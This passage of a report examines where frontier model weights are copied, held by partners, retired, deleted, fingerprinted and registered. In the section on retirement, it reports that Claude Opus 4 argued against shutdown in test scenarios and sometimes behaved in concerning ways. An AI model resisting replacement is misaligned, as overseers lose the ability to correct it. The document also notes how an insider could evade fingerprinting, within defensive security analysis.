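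Other defence and intelligence users reach models through a cloud company. If the company runs the model in a restricted government data centre, the four answers may be closer to those for Bedrock than to those for Los Alamos. In October 2025, Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI offer API access to US national security customers on any provider's cloud.

The table lists the arrangements at the cloud companies and Los Alamos. "Undisclosed" means the answer isn't in the companies' descriptions discussed above.

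| Arrangement | Who controls the site? | Who administers the machines? | Who holds the keys to the weights? | Who can revoke or delete the copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's service on rented servers | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company (hardware) and OpenAI (service) | Undisclosed | OpenAI can delete its files; cloud company can shut off the servers |
| OpenAI models in Microsoft's own service | Microsoft | Microsoft | Undisclosed | Microsoft; OpenAI's rights undisclosed |
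| Claude or OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Undisclosed | AWS; developers' rights undisclosed |
| Claude managed by Google Cloud | Google | Google | Undisclosed | Google; Anthropic's rights undisclosed |
| Claude on Foundry, hosted on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft (infrastructure) and Anthropic (service) | Undisclosed | Anthropic can stop the service; control of stored files undisclosed |
| Claude on Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Undisclosed | Anthropic | Undisclosed | Anthropic |
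| o3 at Los Alamos | The laboratory | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The missing information about who holds the keys matters most for Bedrock and for Google's service, where the developer has no administrators on the machines. If Anthropic holds the keys, it can stop AWS from loading Claude onto another server; otherwise it has to rely on AWS to stop.

### How OpenAI's list of custodians grew

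In October 2023, OpenAI (2023) wrote that it distributed the weights of its most powerful models only to Microsoft. Other companies had to use those models through an API. OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve any decision by either company to deploy a model above a certain capability level.

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI needed more and more chips. In January 2025, Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply new capacity for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it each new contract first (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. The next month, OpenAI had to launch GPT-4.5 in stages. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had "run out of GPUs" (Built In, *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*).

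OpenAI finalised a deal with Google that May. By July, its published list of suppliers included Google Cloud as well as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out GPUs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI lists Google as cloud partner amid growing demand for computing capacity* (2025). Los Alamos made its o3 announcement in August.

Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in a new contract that October. Microsoft (2025) reported that it had extended its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and had kept its rights to model weights and the software that runs them. Its rights to confidential research methods, and to models meant only for research or internal use, last through 2030 or until an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first.

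Microsoft's legal right to use OpenAI's weights probably makes it harder for OpenAI to take back the copies Microsoft has, but it doesn't prove that Microsoft has every model on its servers.

The next agreements brought in new kinds of chip. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) added 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras, which makes unusually large chips for fast answers. The next month, OpenAI (2026) committed to using about 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. The two companies also planned customised OpenAI models for Amazon's products, and Amazon's teams could tailor these models further. Each customised version with its own weights would be another derived copy.

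At that point Azure still had exclusive rights to OpenAI's API, with exceptions such as the one for national security customers. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could offer all its products on any cloud and that Microsoft's own licence was no longer exclusive. The next day, Amazon (2026) announced an expanded partnership with OpenAI. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 became generally available on Bedrock in June (AWS, *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available*, 2026), and the GPT-5.6 models came later.

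OpenAI also publishes a list of the companies that process its business customers' data. The 9 July 2026 version has six under "cloud infrastructure".

| Company | Countries where it processes data |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 23 |
| Oracle | 6 |
| Google | 6 |
| CoreWeave | 5 |
| Cerebras | 2 |
| AWS | 1 |

The six companies process data in 25 different countries, many of which are listed more than once. All six process data in the United States, and four do in the United Kingdom.

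The list is only indirect evidence about weights. A cloud company can store customers' conversations in a country without running a model there, so the weights may be in fewer than 25 countries. The list could also miss some copies, because it doesn't cover clusters that OpenAI uses only for training and probably leaves out services that Microsoft and Amazon sell to their own customers. Even so, OpenAI named one outside company in 2023 and may now have copies at six, in addition to the copy that Los Alamos announced.

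Whether this departs from the 2023 statement depends partly on what "distribute" means. OpenAI could argue that putting weights on a rented CoreWeave server doesn't distribute them, since OpenAI still runs the service. That argument is much harder to make for Bedrock because, if AWS handles OpenAI's models as its documentation describes, OpenAI can't enter the accounts that hold the copies. The Los Alamos case is less clear. The lab's copy of o3 was outside both companies' premises by August 2025, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier that month, so o3 was arguably no longer one of its most powerful models.

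### What a partner adds besides another copy

A new partner usually means a new security domain, so even one server there gives an intruder another way in. A partner such as a cloud company may also have its own suppliers. It may rent its building, buy network equipment from several manufacturers and use contractors to repair its servers. The developer has no contract with most of these firms and may not know who they are. OpenAI's list shows its direct suppliers but not their suppliers.

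Each new country adds a government that can order the operator of a data centre to hand over equipment or let officials in. The cloud company's home government may also have legal power over the same servers. Export rules may restrict where a developer can send its weights.

A new type of chip, such as Trainium, needs its own converted version of the weights. The chip's manufacturer may need to help fix problems, which could give more people access to the weights or to details of the architecture.

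Partners may receive updates late. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Los Alamos announced its deployment on Venado four months later. The laboratory may have installed it before the announcement, but any new version has to be brought onto a classified network through a controlled process. A delay matters more if the developer has found a dangerous flaw in the old weights, because it then has to get every partner to replace them, and the flawed version stays in use until the last partner does.

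### When a partner is the safer place

A large cloud company may protect a copy of the weights better than a young developer could on its own. AWS has spent more than two decades securing other companies' computers, and it designs its own security hardware. A developer only a few years old would struggle to build an equivalent to Mantle while also training new models. The leading developers' own security reportedly reaches only about SL3.

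Much of the evidence for this comes from companies that sell the service, and the less mature providers Anthropic warned about in its risk report may not offer the same advantage.

The benefit also depends on whether the partner's copy replaces a less well-protected one. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of losing its weights in a year and a cloud company has an independent 1% chance (both numbers are invented).

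| Where the weights are | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Developer only | 5% |
| Cloud company only | 1% |
| Both | 1 − (0.95 × 0.99) = 5.95% |

Moving the weights to the cloud company cuts the risk by four-fifths, but adding a copy there while keeping the original raises it by almost one percentage point. A developer gets the full reduction only if it moves everything, including checkpoints and research copies, into the better-protected systems.

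Some customers want a copy nearby because classified work can't go over an ordinary internet connection, and many banks and hospitals have to keep data in a particular country. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Claude on Foundry had no European data zone, a setting that keeps processing within Europe. It quoted an anonymous consultant on Reddit who said that a large Dutch bank had banned the use of Claude through Foundry for this reason. The post is weak evidence of the ban, but Anthropic's guide confirms that the only data zone is in the United States.

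Misuse is also harder to detect when customers keep their data away from the developer. On Bedrock, the developers of earlier models never saw customers' prompts. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic requires customers to share their prompts and the model's answers, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic keeps this data for 30 days, and its staff may review it. A developer can therefore set conditions on a copy that it can't administer, but customers who chose Bedrock to keep their data inside AWS may have to use an older model.

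## What happens to the copies when a model is retired?

When a developer retires a model, it tells customers the date on which their requests will stop working. That date says little about the weights, because ending a service and getting rid of the files are separate jobs. Four things can happen, often months apart:

- **Withdrawal from sale.** The service stops accepting requests for the model. Every copy can stay where it is.
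- **Unloading.** Operators shut down the serving units, which removes the copies in accelerator memory.
- **Deletion.** Staff delete the files from regional stores, disk caches and the master store.
- **Destruction.** Nobody can recover the weights any more from any device, backup or partner's system.

A company can withdraw a model from service in minutes, but destroying every recoverable copy takes far longer, and it may never be possible to prove that none is left.

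### One model with several retirement dates

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and customers could use it through several companies. GitHub (2026) scheduled its removal from Copilot, a coding assistant that offers models from many developers, for 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 30 November 2026 as the retirement date for its own API. Google chose the same date, but AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists the model as available on Bedrock until April 2027.

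| Service | Last day or removal date for Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 1 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's API | 30 November 2026 |
| Google Cloud | 30 November 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 8 April 2027 |

In December 2026, Sonnet 4.5 is retired at Anthropic, but AWS still serves it and so must keep complete copies in memory. The dates differ because Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, while AWS promises at least six months. During the last three of those six months, the developer can charge Bedrock customers more.

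The gap is larger for other Claude models. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 July 2025, but Bedrock offered it in its central Canadian region until 27 November 2026, 16 months later. A cloud platform can also shut a model down before Anthropic retires it. Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* lists 1 August 2025 as the shutdown date for Claude 3 Opus, five months before Anthropic retired it.

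A customer can make a private arrangement with the developer to keep using a model after its final date on Bedrock. Until that date, customers who fine-tuned the model can still start new deployments of their versions, even after AWS has announced its retirement. The number of derived copies in memory could therefore rise between the announcement and the final date.

AWS describes models past their final date as "removed" from the affected regions. That description doesn't establish whether AWS deleted the weights, and neither does Fable 5's absence from Bedrock earlier in 2026.

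### How deletion works

Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the disk's index and marks the space as free. The weights remain on the disk until other data overwrites them, and recovery software can often read them before then.

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (NIST Special Publication 800-88) is the main US guidance on erasing data properly. Its current version, Revision 2 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), replaced one from 2014. It distinguishes three methods, called clear, purge and destroy.

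To clear a drive, software overwrites every location that ordinary commands can reach. This prevents anyone from recovering the data with those commands, but flash drives also have spare memory that the commands can't reach. In their July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a drive with 1,024 GB of memory, of which the user can address 900 GB. The other 124 GB could still hold old data after an overwrite. That is about 6% of a two-terabyte model, or about 25% of the half-terabyte compressed version.

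To purge a drive, the owner typically runs its built-in erase command, which also erases the spare memory. Even a well-equipped laboratory should then be unable to recover the data, and the drive may still be usable. The owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented the command correctly. Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article from a company that sells erasure software, says Revision 2 recommends purging over clearing whenever possible.

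Destroying a drive means melting it, burning it or breaking it into very small particles. Shredding is no longer good enough for sensitive data, because each fragment of a modern drive holds so much data. Connolly adds that Revision 2 no longer counts degaussing, which scrambles a magnetic disk with a strong magnetic field, as destruction.

Cryptographic erase is a form of purging that works on encrypted files. The owner destroys the key and leaves the unreadable files where they are. This takes a fraction of a second, whereas overwriting a 20 TB disk at 250 MB per second takes about 22 hours. It also makes every file encrypted with that key unreadable, including forgotten backups, which matters a great deal for model weights.

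Erasing encrypted weights by destroying the key works only if the owner destroys every copy of the key, and many organisations keep spares in a backup or with a third party. The weights must also have been encrypted before anyone first wrote them to the drive, or an unencrypted version may survive in the drive's spare memory.

Cryptographic erase, which destroys the key needed to decrypt the data, may be the only option in rented cloud storage because the customer can't access the physical drives. For a partner's stored copy, it works only if the partner doesn't also have the key.

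| Method | What it removes | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | The file's index entry | Recovery software |
| Overwriting | Data that ordinary commands can reach | Spare flash memory, drives too damaged to write to |
| Built-in erase command | All data on the drive | A faulty command, a drive that no longer responds |
| Physical destruction | The drive | Fragments that are too large |
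| Destroying the key | Access to everything encrypted with it | Another copy of the key, decrypted files, future code-breaking |

### Copies that survive a deletion

Even when a deletion method works perfectly, the developer may still have a copy somewhere else. Many storage systems take snapshots, which preserve all the files as they were at a given moment. Someone who deletes the weights on Tuesday can recover them from Monday's snapshot until it expires. Backups do the same over longer periods, and checkpoints left over from training may be in another system.

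A copy in a server's disk cache can survive after the master is deleted, because the team that deletes the master may not run the servers. Derived copies are easy to miss and may be encrypted with a different key. Deleting every copy therefore depends on an accurate weight registry, the developer's record of everywhere the weights are stored.

A drive that has stopped responding can't carry out an erase command, but a specialist may still be able to read it. Large data centres replace hardware constantly, and manufacturers often want a faulty drive back before they honour the warranty. Chandramouli and Hibbard treat a drive exchanged under warranty as outside the owner's control, though one sent for repair can count as under control if a contract protects its data. For model weights, it is safer to keep failed drives and destroy them, even if that means paying for replacements.

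In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Morgan Stanley $35 million for failing to wipe old data-centre equipment properly, which exposed customers' data, according to Inventive HQ's *How to Choose a Media Sanitization Method Using NIST 800-88*. One shard of a frontier model on a second-hand drive would be less useful to a buyer than a customer database, since customer records can be read one at a time. A compressed model that fits on one drive would be more useful than a shard, because the buyer would have the whole model.

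### Why keep the old weights?

Deleting a retired model leaves a developer with fewer things to protect, but there are good reasons to keep it. Researchers who published results about a model need the same weights to check those results. Investigators may want to rerun a model that caused an incident, since its successor might behave differently. If a company expects a lawsuit, a legal hold may require it to preserve potential evidence, which can include a model. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise organisations to consult the staff responsible for privacy and record-keeping before erasing anything.

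Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) made a public promise to keep old weights. It covers all the models that Anthropic has released publicly, and all those it deploys for significant internal use from then on. Anthropic will keep them for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons for concern about retiring models:

- **Safety.** In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it no others, it sometimes behaved in ways Anthropic found concerning.
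- **Users.** Some people value a particular model's character even when newer models are more capable.
- **Research.** Comparing old models with new ones can still teach researchers a lot.
- **Model welfare.** Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic calls this the most speculative of the four.

The safety argument is that a model is less likely to resist retirement if retirement is reversible. This is plausible, but the announcement includes no test of whether learning of the promise changes how models behave. The research argument is stronger, because nobody can study deleted weights.

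Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and to store the record with the weights. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers were broadly neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then introduced both, though it doesn't commit to acting on such requests.

Keeping one complete copy of each model would satisfy the promise. The promise doesn't cover training checkpoints, helpful-only versions or customers' fine-tuned versions, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company can use the weights.

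Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to API customers on request, as *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains. It also gave the model a newsletter, because in its retirement interview the model had expressed interest in sharing its reflections. Keeping Opus 3 available still requires copies in accelerator memory. Anthropic has not promised to keep other models available after retirement, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. Its current deprecation page restates the promise to preserve weights and adds that the company hopes to make past models publicly available again.

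Other developers' intentions are harder to compare. Zvi (2025), in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called Anthropic's steps excellent and said they went beyond anything he had seen elsewhere. That is one commentator's judgement from the week of the announcement, and a company can keep its old weights without saying so, as Zvi assumed Anthropic had already been doing. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's weights may prevent OpenAI from having all copies of an old model destroyed. When Meta or DeepSeek publishes a model, anyone who downloads the weights can keep them, so preservation no longer depends on the developer.

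Zvi also pointed out that the promise is tied to Anthropic's lifetime. If the company failed, someone else would have to take custody of weights that might still be too dangerous to publish, so he suggested arranging for a successor in advance.

### An archive compared with a live fleet

A developer can keep old weights and still keep the number of copies small. Anthropic lists 20 retired model versions, from Claude 1.0 to Sonnet 4.5. Even if each took up two terabytes, which is probably too much for the older ones, one copy of all 20 would take up 40 TB and fit on a few large hard drives. By comparison, the hypothetical service with a billion users needed between 115 and 54,320 copies of a single model in memory.

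An archive can also be much better protected than a fleet. It doesn't have to answer requests, so it can be encrypted and disconnected from any network, with the key stored elsewhere. A thief would have to reach the drives in person and also get the key.

Archived weights are difficult to protect because they have to stay secure for so long. Suppose a live fleet has a 5% chance of a theft each year and runs for two years, while an archive has a 0.1% chance each year and lasts for 40 (all these numbers are invented). The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95² = 9.8% for the fleet and 1 − 0.999⁴⁰ = 3.9% for the archive. The fleet's risk is 50 times the archive's in a single year, but only about 2.5 times over their full lifetimes. A single theft from the archive could also take every model in it.

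Old weights usually lose value. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing the old one. The old weights may keep some value, for instance if the model has memorised confidential data or an attacker can use it to find weaknesses that its successor shares.

Encryption can also become outdated. *Post Quantum Cryptography Update* (Suhler, 2025) gives 2035 as the deadline for US national security systems to finish moving to encryption that can resist quantum computers. According to Connolly, Revision 2 of NIST's guidance warns that such computers might make key destruction inadequate for data that stays sensitive for a long time. The older public-key encryption that often protects the keys is probably most vulnerable, since the ciphers commonly used on large files are expected to hold up better. An archive built today may need new encryption within ten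 years, but that won't protect old files that someone has already copied and can store until quantum computers can decrypt them.

Drives wear out, so staff have to move the archive to new ones from time to time and destroy the old ones. To guard against fire or a failed drive, a developer would want at least two copies in different places. It would also want a spare encryption key, because losing the only key would make the weights permanently unreadable. A spare key does make the weights harder to delete, since destroying one key is no longer enough.

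An archive can preserve Opus 3 almost indefinitely, but serving the model to subscribers puts a copy back on networked machines, where the archive's protections don't apply. A developer can limit this exposure by loading an old model only for a particular study and unloading it afterwards.

### Orders to destroy a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to destroy models they built with improperly obtained data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* reports that the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' information, covered algorithms as well as the data.

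The best-documented case is Everalbum, a photo storage app that the FTC accused in 2021 of misusing customers' pictures to train facial recognition. The FTC order covered "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with users' biometric information. According to the World Privacy Forum, it also covered face embeddings, the lists of numbers that describe each face. Mintz (2024), a law firm, reports that the company had 90 days to delete the models. In January 2022, the company, by then renamed Paravision, told the FTC that it had done so.

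In this report, the company told a regulator that it had destroyed the algorithms, and it risked penalties if it lied. Mintz takes the report as proof that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. It is some evidence of that, but an honest company could still have overlooked a backup.

A regulator may order models destroyed without knowing whether any exist. In 2022 the FTC told WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy any models built from children's data. Nobody had identified any such models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), so the companies had to search for them. The FTC has since used the same remedy against Edmodo, an education company, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

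An order with Everalbum's wording would be much harder for a frontier developer to carry out. "In whole or in part" would cover every checkpoint saved after the improper data entered training, and every compressed and fine-tuned version. The developer could issue a certificate for each drive it wiped, giving the serial number and the method used. For copies at a cloud company or on a classified network, it would need similar records from whoever runs the machines.

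How much a missed copy matters depends on the purpose of the deletion order. The FTC wanted to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have had, and a company makes no money from a forgotten backup that nobody uses. If the aim is to keep a dangerous model away from thieves, they could still steal it from that backup.

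## How can a developer find and count its copies, and who requires it?

A developer can delete only the copies it knows about. RAND's security benchmarks address unknown copies starting at SL2, the level meant to stop most opportunistic professional attackers. At SL2, the developer keeps its weights encrypted on servers with access controls, never on laptops, and stores the keys in a key management system. The same rules apply to copies that researchers may have made on other servers without telling anyone. RAND lets the developer either prevent people from making copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for them.

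Neither option requires a count. A developer could meet SL2 with hundreds of copies without knowing the total, as long as every copy was on a suitable server. At SL3, counting is much easier because RAND expects a small number of centrally managed locations, and employees can't simply make another copy.

A careful developer would both try to prevent copying and search for copies. Prevention works from the start but fails if the security team has overlooked a way to copy the files. A search finds a copy only after someone has made it, possibly weeks later.

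### Searching by name, size and hash

The search that takes the least effort is to read lists of files without opening them. Weight files often have recognisable endings, such as ".safetensors", and they are unusually large. For a model with one trillion parameters, any folder of about 2 TB, 1 TB or 0.5 TB is worth checking, as is one of 12 to 14 TB, which could be a training checkpoint. But anyone can rename a file, and size is a poor clue if someone has packed the weights into an archive with other data.

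A cryptographic hash is more exact. A hash function such as SHA-256 calculates a 256-bit number from a file of any length. Identical files always have the same hash, and in practice different files never do. Even a tiny change produces a completely different hash. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

A developer can keep a list of its weight files' hashes, hash the large files on its other machines and look for matches. This finds exact duplicates, even if they have been renamed. A hypothetical model with only four weights, stored in one file, illustrates what this method misses.

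| Version | Weights | Does the hash match? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.731, −0.248, 0.052, −0.915 | Yes |
| Renamed duplicate | 0.731, −0.248, 0.052, −0.915 | Yes |
| Re-sharded into two files | 0.731, −0.248 and 0.052, −0.915 | No, for either file |
| Compressed (rounded to the nearest quarter) | 0.75, −0.25, 0, −1 | No |
| Fine-tuned | 0.733, −0.248, 0.051, −0.915 | No |

The re-sharded version contains the same numbers as the original, but neither of its files has the same bytes. A developer can still recognize some re-sharded copies by hashing each of the model's matrices separately, because a matrix keeps its hash when it moves to another file. This method fails when serving software splits the matrices across chips. It also fails for compressed and fine-tuned versions, because their numbers have changed. Encrypted files are even harder to identify, because the same weights have different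 bytes under every key.

Hashing also takes time. A server that reads 2 GB per second needs about 17 minutes for a two-terabyte model. Reading all 240 petabytes of Meta's Llama 3 storage would take 33 hours at the system's full sustained speed, and training would have to stop in the meantime. A developer would do better to check names and sizes everywhere and hash only the large unexplained files.

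### Recognising weights that have changed

Weight fingerprinting checks for similar numbers instead of identical bytes. One simple measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions and close to 0 when the lists are long and unrelated. In the four-weight example, the similarity to the original is 0.999 for the compressed version and rounds to 1.000 for the fine-tuned version.

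*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this measure and five others on 56 public models from seven families, including fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions. Comparing these with 14 source models gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. Cosine similarity identified 91.7% of the related pairs it could be used on, with no false matches. That score excludes models compressed with GPTQ, a common method, because cosine similarity couldn't compare them. A second weight-based method, which still works if someone has rearranged the weights, identified 93.9%, also with no false matches.

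TrFP, the paper's own method, made no mistakes in this test. It runs the two models being compared on the same 200 prompts and records how much each layer changes the model's internal numbers. Models from the same source tend to show the same pattern of changes. Because TrFP has to run the suspect model, searching for copies of a large model requires a serving unit and puts a temporary copy of the suspect weights into memory.

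He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, use only the files. Their method works as follows:

1. In each layer, it takes the "gate" matrix, which controls how strongly the layer passes on its intermediate signals.
2. It calculates the matrix's largest singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches its input in different directions, and divides each by their total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on.
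3. It calculates f = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), which is roughly the number of directions that matter. If 50 directions are equally strong, f is 50.
4. It averages f over eight groups of layers, so that eight numbers represent the whole model.
5. It compares the eight numbers for two models by their squared correlation.

A 4-bit version of one model scored 0.93 against the original, and an 8-bit version scored 0.91. No unrelated pair in the same test scored above 0.23. In a larger test of 120 pairs, the method found 90% of the related pairs and wrongly matched 4.44% of the unrelated ones.

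| Method | What it needs | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the weights | Weight files | 91.7% | 0% |
| Comparison that allows for rearranged weights | Weight files | 93.9% | 0% |
| Method of He and colleagues | Weight files | 90% | 4.44% |
| TrFP | Running the model | 100% | 0% |
| REEF, an older method | Running the model | 100% | 100% |

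He's method was tested on a different set of models, so its results aren't directly comparable with the rest. REEF's score shows why the false matches matter, because at the threshold in this test REEF labeled every pair as related. It compares the models' internal numbers directly, and Tang and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar text come to represent it in similar ways, even if they share no weights.

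The weight-based methods failed mostly on heavily altered models. Tang and colleagues compared Llama 2 with a version that other researchers had trained on another 500 billion tokens. Cosine similarity fell to 0.53, just above the threshold of 0.5, and the other weight-based method's score fell to 0.02. Pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller, reduced cosine similarity to about 0.03 or less. Newer weight-based methods may do better. *SELF* (2025) reports that its fingerprint matched pruned versions of Llama 2, as well as fine-tuned versions that both older methods had missed.

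Even a low rate of false matches causes a lot of work in a large search. Suppose a developer finds 1,000 unexplained sets of weights, of which 20 derive from its best model. At the rates He and colleagues measured, the search would find 18 of the 20 and also flag about 44 of the 980 unrelated sets. Staff would then have to investigate about 62 sets.

An insider could also disguise a copy. In a test by He and colleagues, deliberately altering one model's gate matrices lowered its similarity to 0.89, just below the 0.9 threshold used in their larger test. The altered model was only about 3% worse at predicting text. Disguise is less of a problem with the forgotten checkpoints and temporary copies that RAND warned about, because nobody has tried to hide those.

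The largest models Tang and colleagues tested had 14 billion parameters, about a seventieth the size of a trillion-parameter model. They say more study is needed on larger models and on the risk that unrelated models in a large registry have matching fingerprints by chance. The published accuracy is therefore encouraging for compressed and lightly fine-tuned copies, but it doesn't show how well a search would work at a frontier developer.

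A search covers only the machines that the search program can read. It can't read the accounts that AWS keeps for Bedrock, for example, so AWS would have to search those itself. The program also needs permission to read files across the company, which makes its account valuable to a thief. The developer can reduce this risk by running the program on each storage system and letting it send back only hashes and fingerprints.

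### One route for making copies

Prevention starts with removing most people's ability to copy the files. Staff and automated jobs then have to go through a single copying service:

1. Someone requests a copy and gives the version, the destination, the purpose and an end date.
2. The service checks that the destination is an approved machine. For an unusual request, a second person has to agree.
3. The service creates an entry in the weight registry and sends the encrypted files.
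4. The destination asks the key service for the decryption key. The key service looks for the registry entry, and can also demand attestation of the machine's software, before it releases the key.
5. The machine reports when it loads the model into accelerator memory and when it unloads it.
6. On the end date, the service deletes the files and closes the entry, unless someone has renewed it.

The copying service, the key service and the machines record each of these events in logs. RAND recommends a "write-but-no-edit" system, where programs can add records but nobody can change old ones. Otherwise, an intruder who copied the weights could also erase the evidence.

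The key log is especially useful because it covers copies made outside the approved route. If an engineer copies the encrypted files with an old storage tool, the copying service doesn't record it. But the engineer can't use the files without requesting the key, and the key log records that request.

Encryption no longer protects the weights once a machine has decrypted them. An administrator who can read that machine's memory can copy the weights without requesting another key, and neither log will show it. At SL3, RAND therefore wants even authorised users to reach the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult. The security team has to check these interfaces carefully, because someone could run a function that returns one weight at a time until they have the entire model.

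Training needs a different version of this process because a cluster may replace the weights on its generating machines every few seconds, which is too often to approve each update. The developer can approve the whole job and list the machines that may receive weights, then raise an alarm if the job sends weights anywhere else. If a replacement machine joins, the system adds it to the list automatically.

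### What to record about each copy

A registry doesn't need to be complicated. For each copy, it should contain enough information for someone to find the copy, judge how exposed it is and decide whether it should still exist. An entry for an invented model might look like this:

| Field | Example | Reason for recording it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model M, release 2, 8-bit | Identifies the weights |
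| Parent | Model M, release 2, 16-bit | Links a derived copy to its source |
| Format | 8-bit, Nvidia layout, 1 TB | Shows what a search should look for |
| Location | Storage system 4, Frankfurt | Shows where to find it and which security domain it is in |
| Custodian | Cloud company X | Shows who can inspect or delete it |
| Key holder | Developer's key service | Shows who can make it readable |
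| Purpose | Regional store for customer service | Helps staff decide whether they still need it |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 | Prompts someone to renew or delete it |

The parent field is most useful when something goes wrong. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw in release 2, it can follow the links to every compressed, converted or fine-tuned version. Without those links, it would have to find these versions by fingerprinting.

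A forgotten copy normally stays on the disk, but if it has an expiry date, the service deletes it. Automatic deletion is risky for a master file or an archive, so the expiry date on those entries should prompt a review instead.

Copies in accelerator memory come and go too quickly for people to register by hand, but the software that starts serving units can create and close their entries. The high case for the service with a billion users would require more than 54,000 entries, which is a small database. Memory shards don't need separate entries if the serving unit's entry lists all the machines it uses.

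### Finding a missing copy

Reconciliation means checking the registry against the logs, much as an accountant checks a company's books against its bank statements. For stored copies, the calculation is:

**copies at the end = copies at the start + copies written − copies deleted**

Suppose the registry lists three stored copies of a model on Monday: the master, a backup and one in regional store A. By Friday, the storage systems and the key service have logged these events:

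| Day | Event | Machine | In the registry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Files written | Regional store B | Yes |
| Wednesday | Files written | Test server 7 | No |
| Wednesday | Key released | Test server 7 | No |
| Wednesday | Model loaded | Test server 7 | No |
| Thursday | Model unloaded | Test server 7 | No |
| Friday | Files deleted | Regional store A | Yes |

According to the logs, there should be 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 stored copies on Friday. The registry lists three: the master, the backup and the one in store B. The fourth is on test server 7, where an engineer may have been investigating a fault. Unloading the model on Thursday removed it from memory, but there is no record of anyone deleting the files, so they are probably still on the disk.

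In this example, the key service also wrongly released a key to a machine with no registry entry. The developer needs to fix that fault as well as delete the files.

Staff should also check for the opposite mismatch, a backup that the registry lists but nobody can find. Someone may have deleted it without closing the entry, or taken a failed drive out of the building with the weights still on it.

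Reconciliation can't find a copy that appears in neither the registry nor the logs. Someone may have made it before the logs began, or copied decrypted weights straight from memory. The developer still needs to search regularly for such copies, at least on its own network.

### The European registry duty

The clearest official demand for a registry is in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote the Code to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The chapter lists objectives for protecting "unreleased model parameters", meaning weights that the developer hasn't published. The first is "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations". The method listed for this is "a secure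 internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored".

The wording calls for a list of places and doesn't mention a number. It also refers to stored parameters, which probably excludes copies held only in accelerator memory. In the small example from the first section, with three storage servers and two serving units of eight chips each, a registry of stored weights would list three devices. If the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, took "stored" to include accelerator memory, the developer would have to list all 19.

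"All devices and locations" has no exception for partners, so it should include the copies at AWS, Google or Microsoft. Where the developer has no access, it would need the partner to report the copies it holds.

Other measures in the chapter support the registry. Signatories commit to controlling access to every device that stores weights and to setting off an alert if someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device. They should decrypt weights only into memory that loses its contents without power, so a server's disk cache would have to stay encrypted.

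The duty has several limits:

- It applies only to models with "systemic risk", the law's term for dangers that the most advanced models could pose on a large scale.
- A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.
- Protection can increase in stages as a model becomes more capable during development, so an early checkpoint may need less than a finished model.
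- The duty ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

These limits matter for retired models. A developer that archives old weights should also keep them in its registry. But once a better open model appears, the old one becomes exempt, and the developer may drop it from the registry, even if its weights contain confidential data.

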